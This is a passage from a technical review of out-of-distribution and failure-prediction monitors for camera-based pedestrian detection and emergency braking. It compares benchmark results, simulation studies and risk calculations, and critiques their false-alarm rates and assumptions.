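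These are also best-case figures, since the team chose the threshold separately for each image, which a car could not do. But some of the errors may reflect differences between datasets. The A2D2 labels are finer than those of Cityscapes, and some BDD100K cameras do not point straight ahead. KITTI-360, where two of the three networks passed on the validation set, follows the Cityscapes labelling rules.

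More recent tests score detected boxes. Lee and colleagues used a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K and compared its detections on that dataset with those on unfamiliar images, which were everyday photographs from the large collections COCO and OpenImages. They also tested their own monitor, PLUM, which measures the Mahalanobis distance in the last layer of the general image network and ranks each box only against familiar boxes of similar size and position.

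| Monitor | Unfamiliar boxes accepted (COCO / OpenImages) | AUROC (COCO / OpenImages) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 81% / 79% | 0.76 / 0.77 |
| Energy | 60% / 56% | 0.77 / 0.79 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 57% / 59% | 0.88 / 0.87 |
| Nearest neighbour | 43% / 39% | 0.90 / 0.91 |
| SAFE | 24% / 14% | 0.92 / 0.95 |
| PLUM | 24% / 14% | 0.95 / 0.98 |

AUROC can be misleading. The energy and Mahalanobis monitors differ by about 0.1 in AUROC but accept nearly the same share of unfamiliar boxes at the tested threshold. The ranking of monitors also depends on the detector's training data. When the detector was trained on PASCAL-VOC, a set of everyday photographs, the Mahalanobis monitor accepted about 97% of unfamiliar boxes.

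Even the best results in the table come with many false alarms. The test included 206,339 familiar boxes, so a 5% false-alarm rate means about 10,300 wrongly flagged boxes. SAFE caught about 1,800 of the 2,382 unfamiliar boxes from COCO, so only 15% of its alarms would be for unfamiliar objects. The BDD100K validation set has 10,000 images with about 20 detected boxes each, so there would be roughly one false alarm per image. A car could ignore most of these false alarms by checking only the boxes in its path.

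False alarms are also unevenly distributed. When Lee and colleagues applied a single threshold to all boxes, the false-alarm rate on driving images ranged from 0% to 36.6%, depending on the box's size and whether it touched the edge of the image. Correcting for size alone left one group at 36.2%, but correcting for edge contact as well lowered the highest rate to 5.3%. The badly affected boxes were therefore at the edge, where a pedestrian entering from the side first appears. With a blocking alarm and the error rates of the earlier worked example, a 36% false-alarm rate for such pedestrians would raise the share missed from 2% to about 37%. PLUM's ranking keeps the false-alarm rate between 2.6% and 5.8% in every group.

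### Familiar objects in the "unfamiliar" images

The benchmark behind these figures counts every box the detector draws on an unfamiliar image as an error that the monitor should flag, because it assumes that these images contain none of the detector's classes. Montoya and colleagues inspected the images and found that some do. Some show people or parts of people, both labelled and unlabelled. Others show dining tables, a PASCAL-VOC class, but only the spoons, glasses and food are labelled.

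The people in these photographs are the serious problem for a driving detector. If the detector correctly boxes one of them, the benchmark counts the box as unfamiliar and scores the monitor as correct for flagging it. A blocking alarm that did the same would stop the car from braking for a pedestrian. The benchmark can make the opposite mistake on the driving images, where it counts every box as familiar. If the detector mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian and the monitor flags the box, the benchmark counts a false alarm, although a blocking alarm would have been right.

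*FindMeIfYouCan* provides a cleaned set of images, but Lee and colleagues still report results on the standard benchmark. They do test for a related flaw, which is that a monitor might be responding to the camera or the style of the photograph instead of the object, because the familiar and unfamiliar images come from different collections. They placed boxes on empty background, where a good monitor should be unable to tell the collections apart. On the driving images, PLUM's AUROC for these empty boxes stayed within 0.06 of chance. In one test with PASCAL-VOC it reached 0.735, so part of its success there did not depend on the objects. They also cite a 2025 study by Caldarella, Ricci and Aljundi in which the advantage of VOS largely disappeared when familiar and unfamiliar objects came from the same collection.

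Image classification has the same problem. *ICONIC-444* (2026) notes that test sets for ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, include unfamiliar classes that overlap with familiar ones, such as "hayfield" and "hay", and pictures of the sky that contain airplanes, a familiar class. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) searched ImageNet's validation images for mislabelled pictures that belong to none of its classes and found 655 usable ones. Because these pictures come from the same source as the familiar ones, a monitor has fewer irrelevant clues to rely on. No combination of classifier and monitor achieved an FPR95 below 51%. The result concerns whole photographs with one label each, but it suggests that scores like those in the table above would worsen if the unfamiliar objects appeared in ordinary road images.

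### Obstacles without a box

A monitor that scores the detector's boxes cannot flag an obstacle that the detector has not boxed. The risk analysis uses u for the share of missed obstacles that the monitor flags, so u is zero for obstacles without a box, and a braking alarm cannot help with them. The monitor can still reject a false report or flag a deer that the detector has boxed as a pedestrian.

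Montoya and colleagues found that, in the standard benchmark, a Faster R-CNN trained on driving images drew no boxes on 59% of the OpenImages photographs and 45% of those from COCO. AUROC and FPR95 leave these images out. A monitor that checks only boxes could therefore get a perfect published score while raising an alarm on at most 41% of the OpenImages photographs. These are everyday photographs, so the shares on a road may be quite different.

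Montoya and colleagues then used the labelled positions of the unknown objects to count how many the detector and monitor together found. When the unknown objects resembled familiar ones, such as a zebra for a detector trained to detect horses, the pair correctly identified about 14%. For the driving detectors, whose unfamiliar images differed most from the training data, the figure was about 3% with monitors based on the output and about 9% with those based on features. Very strange objects are the easiest for an image classifier's monitor to flag, but a detector misses them most often. The counts are accurate only if every unknown object is labelled, and some in the data are not.

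Lowering the detector's confidence threshold would give the monitor more boxes to check, including more on shadows and empty road. Each of these false boxes can cause false braking if the monitor accepts it.

### Predicting missed people

Closing the gap requires a monitor that uses the whole image to estimate whether the detector has missed something. Dario and colleagues trace the idea to a system that Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub built in 2019 to warn when a detector misses a traffic sign. In 2021 Yang and colleagues used a detector's uncertainty to predict its misses, and DECIDER (2024) trained a separate classifier to predict when a model would fail.

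Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, applied the idea to detecting people. They describe their method, KGFP, as the first to predict failures specifically on safety-critical classes, although the traffic-sign system had a similar aim. They label training images using the detector's results. An image is "unsafe" if at least one person in it has no matching box with an IoU of 0.5 or more, and "safe" otherwise.

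KGFP compares two descriptions of the same image. One comes from the internal features of the detector, YOLOv8, at three levels of detail for small, medium and large objects. The other comes from DINO, a general image network that learned from unlabelled photographs. Additional layers combine the three levels, relate them to DINO's description and reduce each side to 64 numbers, e_d for the detector and e_w for DINO. The monitor's score is the cosine of the angle between them:

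s = (e_d · e_w) / (‖e_d‖ ‖e_w‖)

Training leaves YOLOv8 and DINO fixed and adjusts only the additional layers, so that the angle is small for safe images and large for unsafe ones. The monitor raises an alarm when s falls below 0.843, a threshold the team set to flag 5% of safe images. They chose an angle because two random lists of 64 numbers are almost always close to perpendicular, so an input that neither network can process meaningfully should produce an alarm.

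The team trained KGFP and set its threshold on 64,115 COCO photographs with people in them. They tested it on another 2,693 and on six kinds of unfamiliar image: cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos, and scenes with rain, snow or fog. For comparison, they fitted three OOD monitors to the detector's features on safe images only. One uses nearest neighbours, ViM measures how much of an image's features lies outside the directions in which familiar features mainly vary, and GRAM checks whether the relations between features stay within the range seen in training.

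The main measure is the share of people the detector finds in images the monitor accepts. A monitor that rejected images at random would leave this share unchanged. The AUROC columns show how well each monitor separates unsafe from safe images.

| Monitor | People found, COCO | People found, bad weather | People found, six unfamiliar kinds | AUROC, COCO | AUROC, six unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
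| None | 64.3% | 66.1% | 29.1% | – | – |
| GRAM | 65.4% | 67.8% | 29.8% | 0.525 | 0.524 |
| ViM | 65.5% | 67.3% | 32.4% | 0.533 | 0.662 |
| Nearest neighbour | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.8% | 0.543 | 0.689 |
| KGFP | 84.5% | 71.4% | 34.2% | 0.929 | 0.803 |

On ordinary photographs, the OOD monitors were barely better than chance at predicting a missed person, while KGFP was very good at it. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because only KGFP learned from examples of misses. A simpler network trained with the same labels on DINO's features alone reached 69.1%. KGFP reached 83.7% when the team replaced its angle with an ordinary classifier, so the angle adds less than one percentage point. Most of the gain seems to come from training on the detector's errors with access to the detector's features. DINO's contribution is unclear because the comparison includes no monitor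 trained with these labels on the detector's features alone.

The improvement shrinks on unfamiliar images. In bad weather, the detector missed 28.6% of the people in the images that KGFP accepted, compared with 33.9% without a monitor. In cartoons, it missed about four out of five people in accepted images, so an unfamiliar input does not reliably produce an alarm. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both familiar and new kinds of image, but the average for the new kinds in the paper's results is 34.2%.

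A false-alarm rate of 5% is also far too high for a car that acts on every alarm. A camera taking 10 images a second delivers 36,000 an hour. If the detector handled all of them correctly, KGFP would raise 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds. One an hour would require a rate below 0.003%. The true rate on a road could be higher or lower than 5%, because every test photograph contains at least one person and most road images may contain none. The team also set the threshold on YOLOv8's training photographs, and the model's features for those may differ from its features for new images.

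The labels only loosely match what matters for braking. An image is labeled unsafe if the detector misses a single spectator in the background, even if it has found the person in front of the car. The test photographs show four people on average, and the detector has more chances to miss someone in a crowded picture, so KGFP may perform well partly because it recognizes crowds. The comparison did not include a monitor that simply counts people, which would have tested this.

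Running DINO beside the detector takes considerable computing time, which Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure. They suggest checking only every few images, but if someone steps out 10 m ahead of the car, the alarm could then come too late to be of much use.

### Unfamiliar inputs or detector errors

According to Dario and colleagues, *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) distinguished the training distribution from a model's "scope", the set of inputs on which that model is accurate enough. Braking errors occur on inputs outside the scope.

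On familiar images, the evidence favours monitors designed to detect errors. KGFP has a very large lead on ordinary photographs, and the monitor of internal features also did better on Dario and colleagues' ordinary runway images.

On unfamiliar images, KGFP was still the best on average, but ViM did better on sketches and the nearest-neighbour monitor did better on handmade objects. In the runway tests, the monitor of internal features sometimes flagged a larger share of correct results than of errors. In the heaviest blur, it flagged 21% of the images with errors and 40% of those without. In the heaviest noise, it flagged 6% of the errors and 46% of the correct results. These percentages are calculated from the published shares.

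The missing boxes probably explain this reversal. The runway monitor checks only the features of detected boxes, and heavy noise is likely to make the detector miss the runway. The monitor can then raise an alarm only on images where the detector still finds the runway. KGFP avoids this problem because it examines the whole image. Dario and colleagues address it by running the OOD monitor first to remove badly degraded images, then using the other monitor on the rest.

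For emergency braking, a monitor trained to predict misses is therefore the better candidate on familiar roads, but an OOD monitor may still be needed for fog, glare or a faulty camera. This conclusion is tentative because it relies mainly on one workshop paper about everyday photographs and one study of runways, and neither compares the two monitors on road images or evaluates braking decisions. A test of braking decisions would have to distinguish people in the car's path from people on the pavement, which requires distances and speeds as well as bounding boxes.

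### What stored images leave out

Stored images cannot show how an alarm changes the car's motion. Suppose a camera records a drive at a steady 15 m/s, and a monitor tested on the recording raises an alarm that would brake the car at 8 m/s². After one second, the braking car would have travelled 11 m, but the recorded car has travelled 15 m, so the images show a pedestrian ahead 4 m closer than she would be. This error grows with each later image. A larger, nearer pedestrian may be easier to detect, so the recording cannot reliably show whether the detector would have found her after the alarm.

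Single photographs, such as those in COCO, are not part of a sequence, so they cannot show whether a false alarm lasts for one frame or for three seconds, which determines whether the car brakes momentarily or stops. No stored image shows how the driver responds to a warning or whether the car behind brakes in time.

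## Simulation studies of monitors that watch the whole camera image

Two studies use the CARLA simulator to test whole-image monitors for emergency braking. A simulator can show how a car's response to an alarm changes the next image, but neither study lets an alarm change the car's motion. One ends each simulated run at the first alarm, and the other scores images saved from simulated drives. The studies do provide evidence on how quickly a monitor reacts and how much computing time it takes from the detector.

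### A braking system that estimates distance

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) simulates a car approaching a stopped car at 90 to 100 km/h from about 100 m away. Twenty times a second, a neural network estimates the distance to the stopped car from the camera image. A second network uses this estimate and the car's speed to set the braking force. The goal is to stop 1 to 3 m short of the stopped car. In one ordinary run, the car started 97.56 m away at 26.9 m/s and stopped after seven seconds, 1.98 m from the stopped car. Its average deceleration was about 3.8 m/s², which is a comfortable stop rather than a last-second emergency one.

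The monitored network outputs a single estimated distance, without the boxes or classes an object detector would produce, according to a companion paper on the same braking system, *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression* (Cai, Li and Koutsoukos, 2020). Every run also contains a stopped car. The study can therefore show what happens when the network's distance estimate is wrong, but not what happens when a detector misses a pedestrian or a car brakes on an empty road.

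Cai and Koutsoukos trained the distance network on 8,160 images with CARLA's rain setting between 0 and 20, out of a maximum of 100, and counted rain above 20 as unfamiliar. The network's average error on test images was 0.56 m. The rain affects only the camera image, not the road's grip. In one run, the rain passed 20 after two seconds, the error grew to almost 11 m, and the car hit the stopped car.

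### Two ways to score a whole image

The first of their monitors uses a variational autoencoder (VAE). An ordinary autoencoder compresses an image into a fixed list of numbers. A VAE's encoder instead gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the list, and the decoder rebuilds the image from values drawn at random from these distributions. Training reduces the reconstruction error and also penalises distributions that stray from a standard normal distribution. For each number, this penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

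KL = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The KL divergence from the standard normal distribution is 0 when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and 4.5 when μ = 3 and σ = 1. Because the decoder learns from random draws, it can turn N draws for one image into N slightly different reconstructions. Each reconstruction has its own error, so the monitor gets N scores from a single image.

Their other monitor, deep support vector data description (SVDD), does without reconstruction. A network φ turns each image into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Training moves the points for familiar images toward a fixed centre c, and the score of a new image x is its squared distance from that centre:

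score = ‖φ(x) − c‖²

The network could make every distance zero by mapping all images to c. To prevent this, the designers leave out the network's constant terms and set c to the network's average output before this stage of training. SVDD produces one score per image but needs only one pass through the network.

### Turning scores into p-values

A reconstruction error of 0.004 is hard to interpret without the errors on familiar images for comparison. Cai and Koutsoukos held back a calibration set of 2,040 familiar images for this purpose. The conformal p-value of a new image is the share of calibration images whose reconstruction error is at least as high as the new image's. If 102 of the 2,040 have errors that high, the p-value is 0.05.

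For familiar images, all p-values are about equally likely, so an alarm at p-values below 0.05 would flag about 5% of them, whichever score the monitor uses. This guarantee requires the new image and the calibration images to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. It does not cover how many unfamiliar images the monitor catches.

A 5% false-alarm rate is too high at 20 images a second, so Cai and Koutsoukos combine several p-values before raising an alarm.

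### Accumulating evidence over several p-values

To combine p-values, they use a martingale, which works like a gambler's money in a fair game. The gambler starts with 1 and multiplies it by εp^(ε−1) for each p-value, where ε is a number between 0 and 1. This factor is large for small p-values, but it averages 1 when all p-values are equally likely. With ε = 0.5, it is 0.5/√p. Two invented sequences show the effect:

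| Images | p-values | Factors | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.6, 0.3, 0.8 | 0.65, 0.91, 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.02, 0.01, 0.03 | 3.5, 5.0, 2.9 | 51 |

Nobody knows the best ε in advance, so the monitor averages over all of them:

M = ∫₀¹ ∏ εpᵢ^(ε−1) dε

M is 0.39 for the first sequence and 48 for the second. If the p-values are independent and uniform, M has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100.

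If an image scores higher than every calibration image, its p-value is 0 and the formula fails because M becomes infinite. *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) adds 1 to both the count and the total when calculating the p-value, so with 2,040 calibration images the smallest possible value would be 1/2,041.

The SVDD monitor computes M from the latest N images and raises an alarm when its logarithm exceeds a threshold. The VAE monitor computes M from the N reconstructions of one image and then keeps a running total, called a cumulative sum or CUSUM:

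Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log Mₜ₋₁ − δ)

The allowance δ stops the total from growing on familiar images, and the monitor raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold τ. With δ = 6 and τ = 156, each image with log M = 25 would add 19 to the total, so the ninth such image in a row would trigger the alarm, after 0.45 s.

The p-values are not independent in either monitor. The VAE monitor compares all N reconstructions with the same image, so a detail that the VAE cannot reproduce raises all N errors together, even if the reconstructions are independent draws, as Cai and Koutsoukos argue. This happened in a familiar run, where a speed-limit sign lowered the p-values until the car had passed it. *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022), an extended version of the study, reports that the values of log M for familiar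 and unfamiliar images overlapped by about 32%. Without the running total, the VAE monitor would have raised many false alarms.

The SVDD monitor has a similar problem because successive camera images are alike. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that its p-values may not be independent. For the extended study, they chose windows of at least ten images because the average correlation between scores fell below 0.1 at that length, but neighbouring images can still be closely related. The 1% bound therefore does not apply to either monitor, and their false-alarm rates depend on how the designers set the thresholds.

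### Results in simulated rain

Cai and Koutsoukos ran 200 simulations. In 108 of them the rain stayed below 20, and in the other 92 it gradually rose above that level. The delay is the average number of images between the moment the rain passed 20 and the alarm. The results for five of the settings were:

| Monitor | False alarms | Missed alarms | Delay in images | Median run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
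| VAE, N = 5 | 2 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 17.9 | 18.7 ms |
| VAE, N = 10 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 18.7 | 37.4 ms |
| VAE, N = 20 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 18.5 | 75.2 ms |
| SVDD, N = 10 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 17.8 | 2.2 ms |
| SVDD, N = 20 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 13.3 | 2.2 ms |

SVDD reacted at least as quickly as the VAE and needed far less computing time. With N = 20, the VAE took 75 ms per image on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. A new image arrived every 50 ms, so the VAE could not have kept up, despite the paper's conclusion that both methods run in real time. A nearest-neighbour search through the raw pixels of all the training images, which the 2022 study added for comparison, took about two seconds per image.

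The absence of false alarms is weak evidence that they are rare. If every familiar run lasted about seven seconds, like the one described above, the 108 runs total about 13 minutes of driving. Zero false alarms in that time is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 an hour. Cai and Koutsoukos also chose the thresholds by searching for settings that met a target delay, apparently on the same runs, so the rates on new runs could be worse.

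A delay of 19 images is almost one second. Suppose the rain passes 20 when the car is two seconds into a run like the ordinary one above, and the car keeps slowing at 3.8 m/s². When the alarm comes, the car is travelling at about 16 m/s and is 35 m from the stopped car. Full braking at 8 m/s² would need about 15 m, so the alarm would come early enough. But an alarm with the same delay would come too late for a pedestrian who steps out 10 m ahead.

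### Unfamiliar images and wrong distances

An alarm about rain is useful only if the distance estimate is wrong, and Cai and Koutsoukos do not report how many of the 92 rainy runs would have ended in a collision. They did report crashes in a second experiment, where they monitored a different network that steers, accelerates and brakes directly from camera images, on roads painted with lines meant to mislead it. The monitors raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the lines caused a crash in only 69, so about a third of the alarms came in runs where the lines caused no crash.

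In the 2022 study, Cai and Koutsoukos tried to make the alarms match the distance network's errors more closely by using saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel influences the network's output. The monitor multiplies each pixel's squared reconstruction error by this influence before averaging, so a badly reproduced traffic sign counts for little if it barely affects the distance estimate. With N = 10, this raised the VAE's average delay from 18.7 to 23.4 images. They consider the later alarm more appropriate because the distance error is still small when the rain has only just passed 20. They didn't measure whether fewer alarms occur when the distance estimate is correct.

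In the companion paper from 2020, Cai and colleagues train the VAE and the distance network together, so that the VAE reconstructs each image partly from the estimated distance. If the network estimates that a nearby car is far away, the reconstruction shows a distant car and differs greatly from the camera image. Cai and colleagues tested the monitor against attacks that made tiny, calculated changes to the pixels so that the network output about 100 m. The monitor caught all 100 attacks, with average delays of one to nine images, and raised no false alarms in 100 normal runs. They note that such attacks may not be possible in the physical world, and the result does not show that the monitor would catch errors caused by rain or unusual vehicles.

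Checking the network's distance estimate as well as the image helps a monitor detect some changes that are hard to see in a single image. *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder* (Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos, 2021) distinguishes covariate shift, such as night instead of day, from target shift and label concept shift. In target shift, some distances become more common than in training, although the images at each distance look the same. In label concept shift, the relation between image and distance changes, for example because future vehicles have a different shape. However, the network computes its estimate from the image, so if a new, smaller vehicle looks exactly like a familiar one farther away, the monitor can't detect the mistake from either the image or the estimate.

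The 2022 study also tested the monitors on real recordings from Ford test cars, with a network that predicts changes in the car's heading. The training images came from a cloudy drive on freeways and bridges, and the unfamiliar ones from a sunny drive through residential streets. Across 50 familiar and 50 unfamiliar sequences of 20 seconds, the monitors raised no false alarms and missed at most one unfamiliar sequence. The average delays were 10 to 16 images, or 1.4 to 2.3 seconds at seven images a second, which is longer than in the simulations. The unfamiliar drive differed in both weather and type of road, so the test can't show which difference triggered the monitors. Like the tests on stored images, it didn't measure braking.

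### A detector and a monitor on one small computer

Yuhas and Easwaran come closer to the arrangement in a real car, because they monitor an object detector and count the computing time of both the detector and the monitor. The detector is YOLOv7-tiny, a small, fast version of YOLO, and an alarm from the monitor triggers braking. The researchers recorded 100 clips of 500 images each while CARLA's autopilot drove through a town. They added artificial rain at ten levels from 0% to 90%, with ten clips at each level.

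Their search included two kinds of monitor. One is a VAE that uses the reconstruction error as its score, as in the study by Cai and Koutsoukos. The other is a β-VAE, which weights the KL penalty differently so that each number in the compressed list tends to respond to one property of the image, such as rain or brightness. After training the β-VAE, the team picked the number that responded best to rain and used its KL divergence as the score. This monitor saves time because it needs only the encoder. But the team chose the number for its response to rain, which is the only unfamiliar condition in the test.

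Both networks run on a Jetson Nano, a small computer with 2 GB of memory and a modest graphics chip. The system processes four images a second, so it has 250 ms for each image, and it discards any result that comes later. The chip runs one network at a time, and the monitor goes first because the detector would otherwise occupy the chip for nearly all the available time.

An earlier paper, *Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran, 2022), tuned a monitor for speed and accuracy but did not account for the monitor and the object detector competing for the same chip. When they share a chip, a larger input image can make the monitor more accurate but cause the detector to finish late.

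### The fault tree with missed deadlines

A fault tree starts from a hazard and works backwards to the combinations of failures that cause it. For the detector alone, Yuhas and Easwaran's tree has two ways to miss an obstacle and one way to brake falsely:

P(missed obstacle) = P(detector overlooks it) + P(detector is late)

P(false braking) = P(detector reports an obstacle where there is none)

With the monitor added, the system misses an obstacle only if the detector overlooks it or is late, and the monitor is also late or raises no alarm. False braking occurs if either the detector or the monitor triggers the brakes when there is no obstacle. A late result never causes braking, so missed deadlines can reduce false braking.

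The total risk is three times the probability of a missed obstacle plus the probability of false braking. Each probability is calculated over the whole set of images.

The tree counts every late result from the detector as a missed obstacle when there is no monitor, even if the road is clear, but with a monitor it counts a late result only if an obstacle is present. This makes the detector alone look worse. Suppose the detector is late on 10% of images and half of those show no obstacle. The formula for the detector alone then adds 3 × 0.10 = 0.30 to the risk, although only 0.15 of that comes from real obstacles. Yuhas and Easwaran do not give the detector's rate of late results at the chosen settings, so the size of the effect is unknown.

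The published formula for missed obstacles with a monitor also appears to contain an error. It multiplies the probability that the detector overlooks an obstacle by the difference between the probability that the monitor raises no alarm in general and the probability that it raises none when the detector is late. If the monitor's alarms are independent of whether the detector is late, these two probabilities are equal and the product is zero. The formula then implies that the system never misses an obstacle that the detector overlooks while running on time, which is wrong. This may be only a misprint, and the team's public code would show which version of the formula produced the results.

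### The search for the lowest risk

Small input images are quick to process, but distant people take up only a few pixels in them. Larger images make the detector more accurate, but it finishes late more often. Yuhas and Easwaran searched over the detector's image size (64 to 480 pixels a side), the monitor's image size (8 to 224 pixels), the type of monitor, and both alarm thresholds.

Each choice of sizes requires training two networks, so trying every combination would take too long. The team used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the risks measured so far and picks the next design by its expected improvement. Testing a new threshold requires no retraining, since the stored scores can be compared with any threshold afterwards. The search rejected every design whose average load on the chip was higher than that of the best detector alone. In repeated trials, it found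 the best design within 30 steps 75% of the time.

| | Detector alone, 4 Hz | Combined, 3 Hz | Combined, 4 Hz | Combined, 5 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum risk | 0.6337 | 0.2735 | 0.2104 | No feasible design |
| Detector's image size | 192 × 192 | 384 × 384 | 160 × 160 | – |
| Detector's confidence threshold | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.14 | – |
| Monitor's image size | – | 16 × 16 | 64 × 64 | – |
| Average use of the chip | 92.5% | 66.5% | 92.3% | – |

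In the best combined design at 4 Hz, the detector used smaller images than it would have alone, which left time for the monitor. The best designs always used the β-VAE monitor, because the reconstruction-based monitor was late too often. At 5 Hz, no design met the conditions on this computer.

The 42.3% risk reduction in the abstract is the absolute difference between 0.6337 and 0.2104. Relative to the detector alone, the reduction is about 67%.

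The minimum risk reported at 3 Hz is 30% higher than at 4 Hz. The best 4 Hz design would also run at 3 Hz, with more time for each image, so the minimum should be no higher unless late results were helping by preventing false braking. Yuhas and Easwaran explain that the networks' accuracy limits how far the risk can fall once there is plenty of time, but this does not explain an increase. Chance differences between training runs, or a search that stopped too early, could explain the increase. Either would mean that the minimum risks are uncertain by several hundredths.

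### How much of the gain comes from the monitor?

Eight of the ten rain levels count as unfamiliar. If the test images are spread evenly over the levels, a perfect OOD monitor would raise an alarm on 80% of them, and the car would brake each time. On a real road, it would trigger an emergency stop four times a second throughout any shower above the 10% level. Yuhas and Easwaran note that false braking accounts for most of the remaining risk in their best design.

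Yuhas and Easwaran's design can be compared with a system that brakes on every image and so needs no detector or monitor. Such a system never misses an obstacle, but it brakes falsely on every image without one. With a severity of 1 for false braking, its risk equals the share of images without obstacles. The paper does not report this share, so readers cannot tell how much better the design is than constant braking.

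If obstacle-free images make up the same share c of every rain level, a perfect monitor causes false braking on 0.8c of all images. This can't exceed the total risk of 0.2104, so c is at most 0.263. Constant braking would then have a risk of at most 0.263, compared with 0.210 for the combined system and 0.634 for the detector alone. Most of the gain would come from braking more often on a set of images in which most contain an obstacle. But a real monitor misses some rainy images, so c could be higher and the monitor's own contribution larger.

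The way the clips were divided also makes the test easier. Each clip has a single rain level, and all the training images come from the 20 clips with 0% or 10% rain. Every familiar test image therefore comes from a clip that also supplied training images, while the rainier images come from drives that are new to both networks. The detector may do worse on the rainier images partly because the streets and traffic are new, and the test would also credit the alarm for coinciding with those errors.

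According to Yuhas and Easwaran, the most important limitation is that the calculated risk is valid only if the test images contain the same mix of unusual cases as real driving. They doubt that anyone can guarantee this for real data, since recording dangerous situations is costly and a simulation may not match the physical car. They also did not study systems that combine a camera with other sensors. SMIRK is one such system, and it uses its monitor to block braking.

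### An independent comparison of the monitors

No other team appears to have repeated the risk calculation, but Kaur and colleagues tested both kinds of VAE monitor in other weather. They trained the monitors on simulated drives in clear daylight and used image software to add gradually increasing fog, snow or darkness. Their own monitor, CODiT, processes 16 images at a time. It alters their order or speed, for example by playing them backwards, and a network predicts which alteration was made. The network should predict poorly on unfamiliar sequences, so its error is used as the score. CODiT repeats this 20 times and combines the p-values. Kaur and colleagues also tested a monitor by Feng and colleagues (2021) that uses the apparent motion between images.

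| AUROC | VAE | β-VAE | Motion between images | CODiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.997 |
| Snow | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Night | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

The VAE monitor, which had caught all 92 rainy runs in Cai and Koutsoukos's own test, was close to chance in all three conditions. The β-VAE did very well in snow and at night, but in fog it tended to rate the foggy images as more familiar than the clear ones. The VAE may have done poorly in fog and darkness because both remove fine detail, which makes an image easier to reconstruct. Kaur and colleagues had an interest in their own method doing well, and they may not have tuned the other monitors as carefully as the designers of those monitors had. Even so, the table is a strong reason not to assume that a monitor that works in rain will also work in fog.

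CODiT can also detect a frozen camera that keeps sending the same image. Each image looks ordinary by itself, so monitors that score images separately detect this fault poorly. A frozen image is dangerous for emergency braking because an obstacle ahead appears to stay at the same distance while the car approaches it. However, at the 4 Hz rate of Yuhas and Easwaran's system, a monitor that needs 16 images would take four seconds to collect its first full set.

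To limit false alarms, Kaur and colleagues take only one image sequence from each calibration drive, so that the calibration sequences are independent. A strict guarantee on the false-alarm rate would also require a fresh calibration set for every new input. That would take too much computing time, so they reuse the same sets and check the false-alarm rate by experiment.

### Acting on alarms and predicting collisions

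*Embedded out-of-distribution detection on an autonomous robot platform* (2021) tested an OOD monitor on a Duckiebot, a small camera-guided robot car. The monitor ran on the robot's own computer, and the robot made a successful emergency stop in 87.5% of trials on a purpose-built braking track. The robot is slow and toy-sized, which makes it much easier to stop than a car.

A monitor can instead predict the collision itself. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, argue that unfamiliar inputs often do no harm. In a simulation of a cart that balances a pole, they changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. The controller often kept the pole upright even when the cart's movements were very unlike those in training. Their monitor therefore forecasts the vehicle's path, calculates the smallest safety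 margin along it, and raises an alarm if that margin may fall below zero. They tested it on predicting collisions between small race cars and fixed obstacles, and between a race car and moving obstacles.

Lin and colleagues note that images or positions recorded over time are not exchangeable, so an ordinary conformal guarantee does not cover them. They use adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts its target error rate δₜ after every step:

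δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here δ is the desired error rate, γ sets the size of the adjustment, and eₜ is 1 if the true value fell outside the predicted range and 0 otherwise. With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, each error lowers δₜ by 0.0095, which widens the next range, and each success raises it by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when one prediction in 20 is wrong.

This works for any sequence of inputs, but only on average over a long time. If δₜ starts at 0.05, the actual error rate over T steps is guaranteed to differ from 5% by at most 0.96/(0.01T). At 20 images a second, a four-second approach to a pedestrian has 80 steps, and the limit is 1.2, which allows any error rate. The limit falls to one percentage point only after 9,600 steps, or eight minutes. Even then, several hundred of the predictions would be wrong, and many of those errors could occur during the approach to a pedestrian.

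The collision monitor also assumes perfect knowledge of the map, the vehicle's state and the obstacles. In emergency braking, information about obstacles has to come from the camera and detector, so the forecast would also omit any pedestrian the detector misses.

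## The SMIRK study of a monitor that checks each detected pedestrian

Borg and colleagues built SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system whose monitor scores only the part of the image inside the detector's box. An alarm during the drive blocks braking for a detected pedestrian, whereas alarms in the simulations of whole-image monitors did not change how the car moved.

Socha, Borg and Henriksson (2022) released the SMIRK system with its training images. RISE, the Swedish research institute responsible for the project, publishes the code with a warning never to use it in a real vehicle. Readers can work out from the published results which pedestrians the monitor rejected.

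### A rural road with one pedestrian

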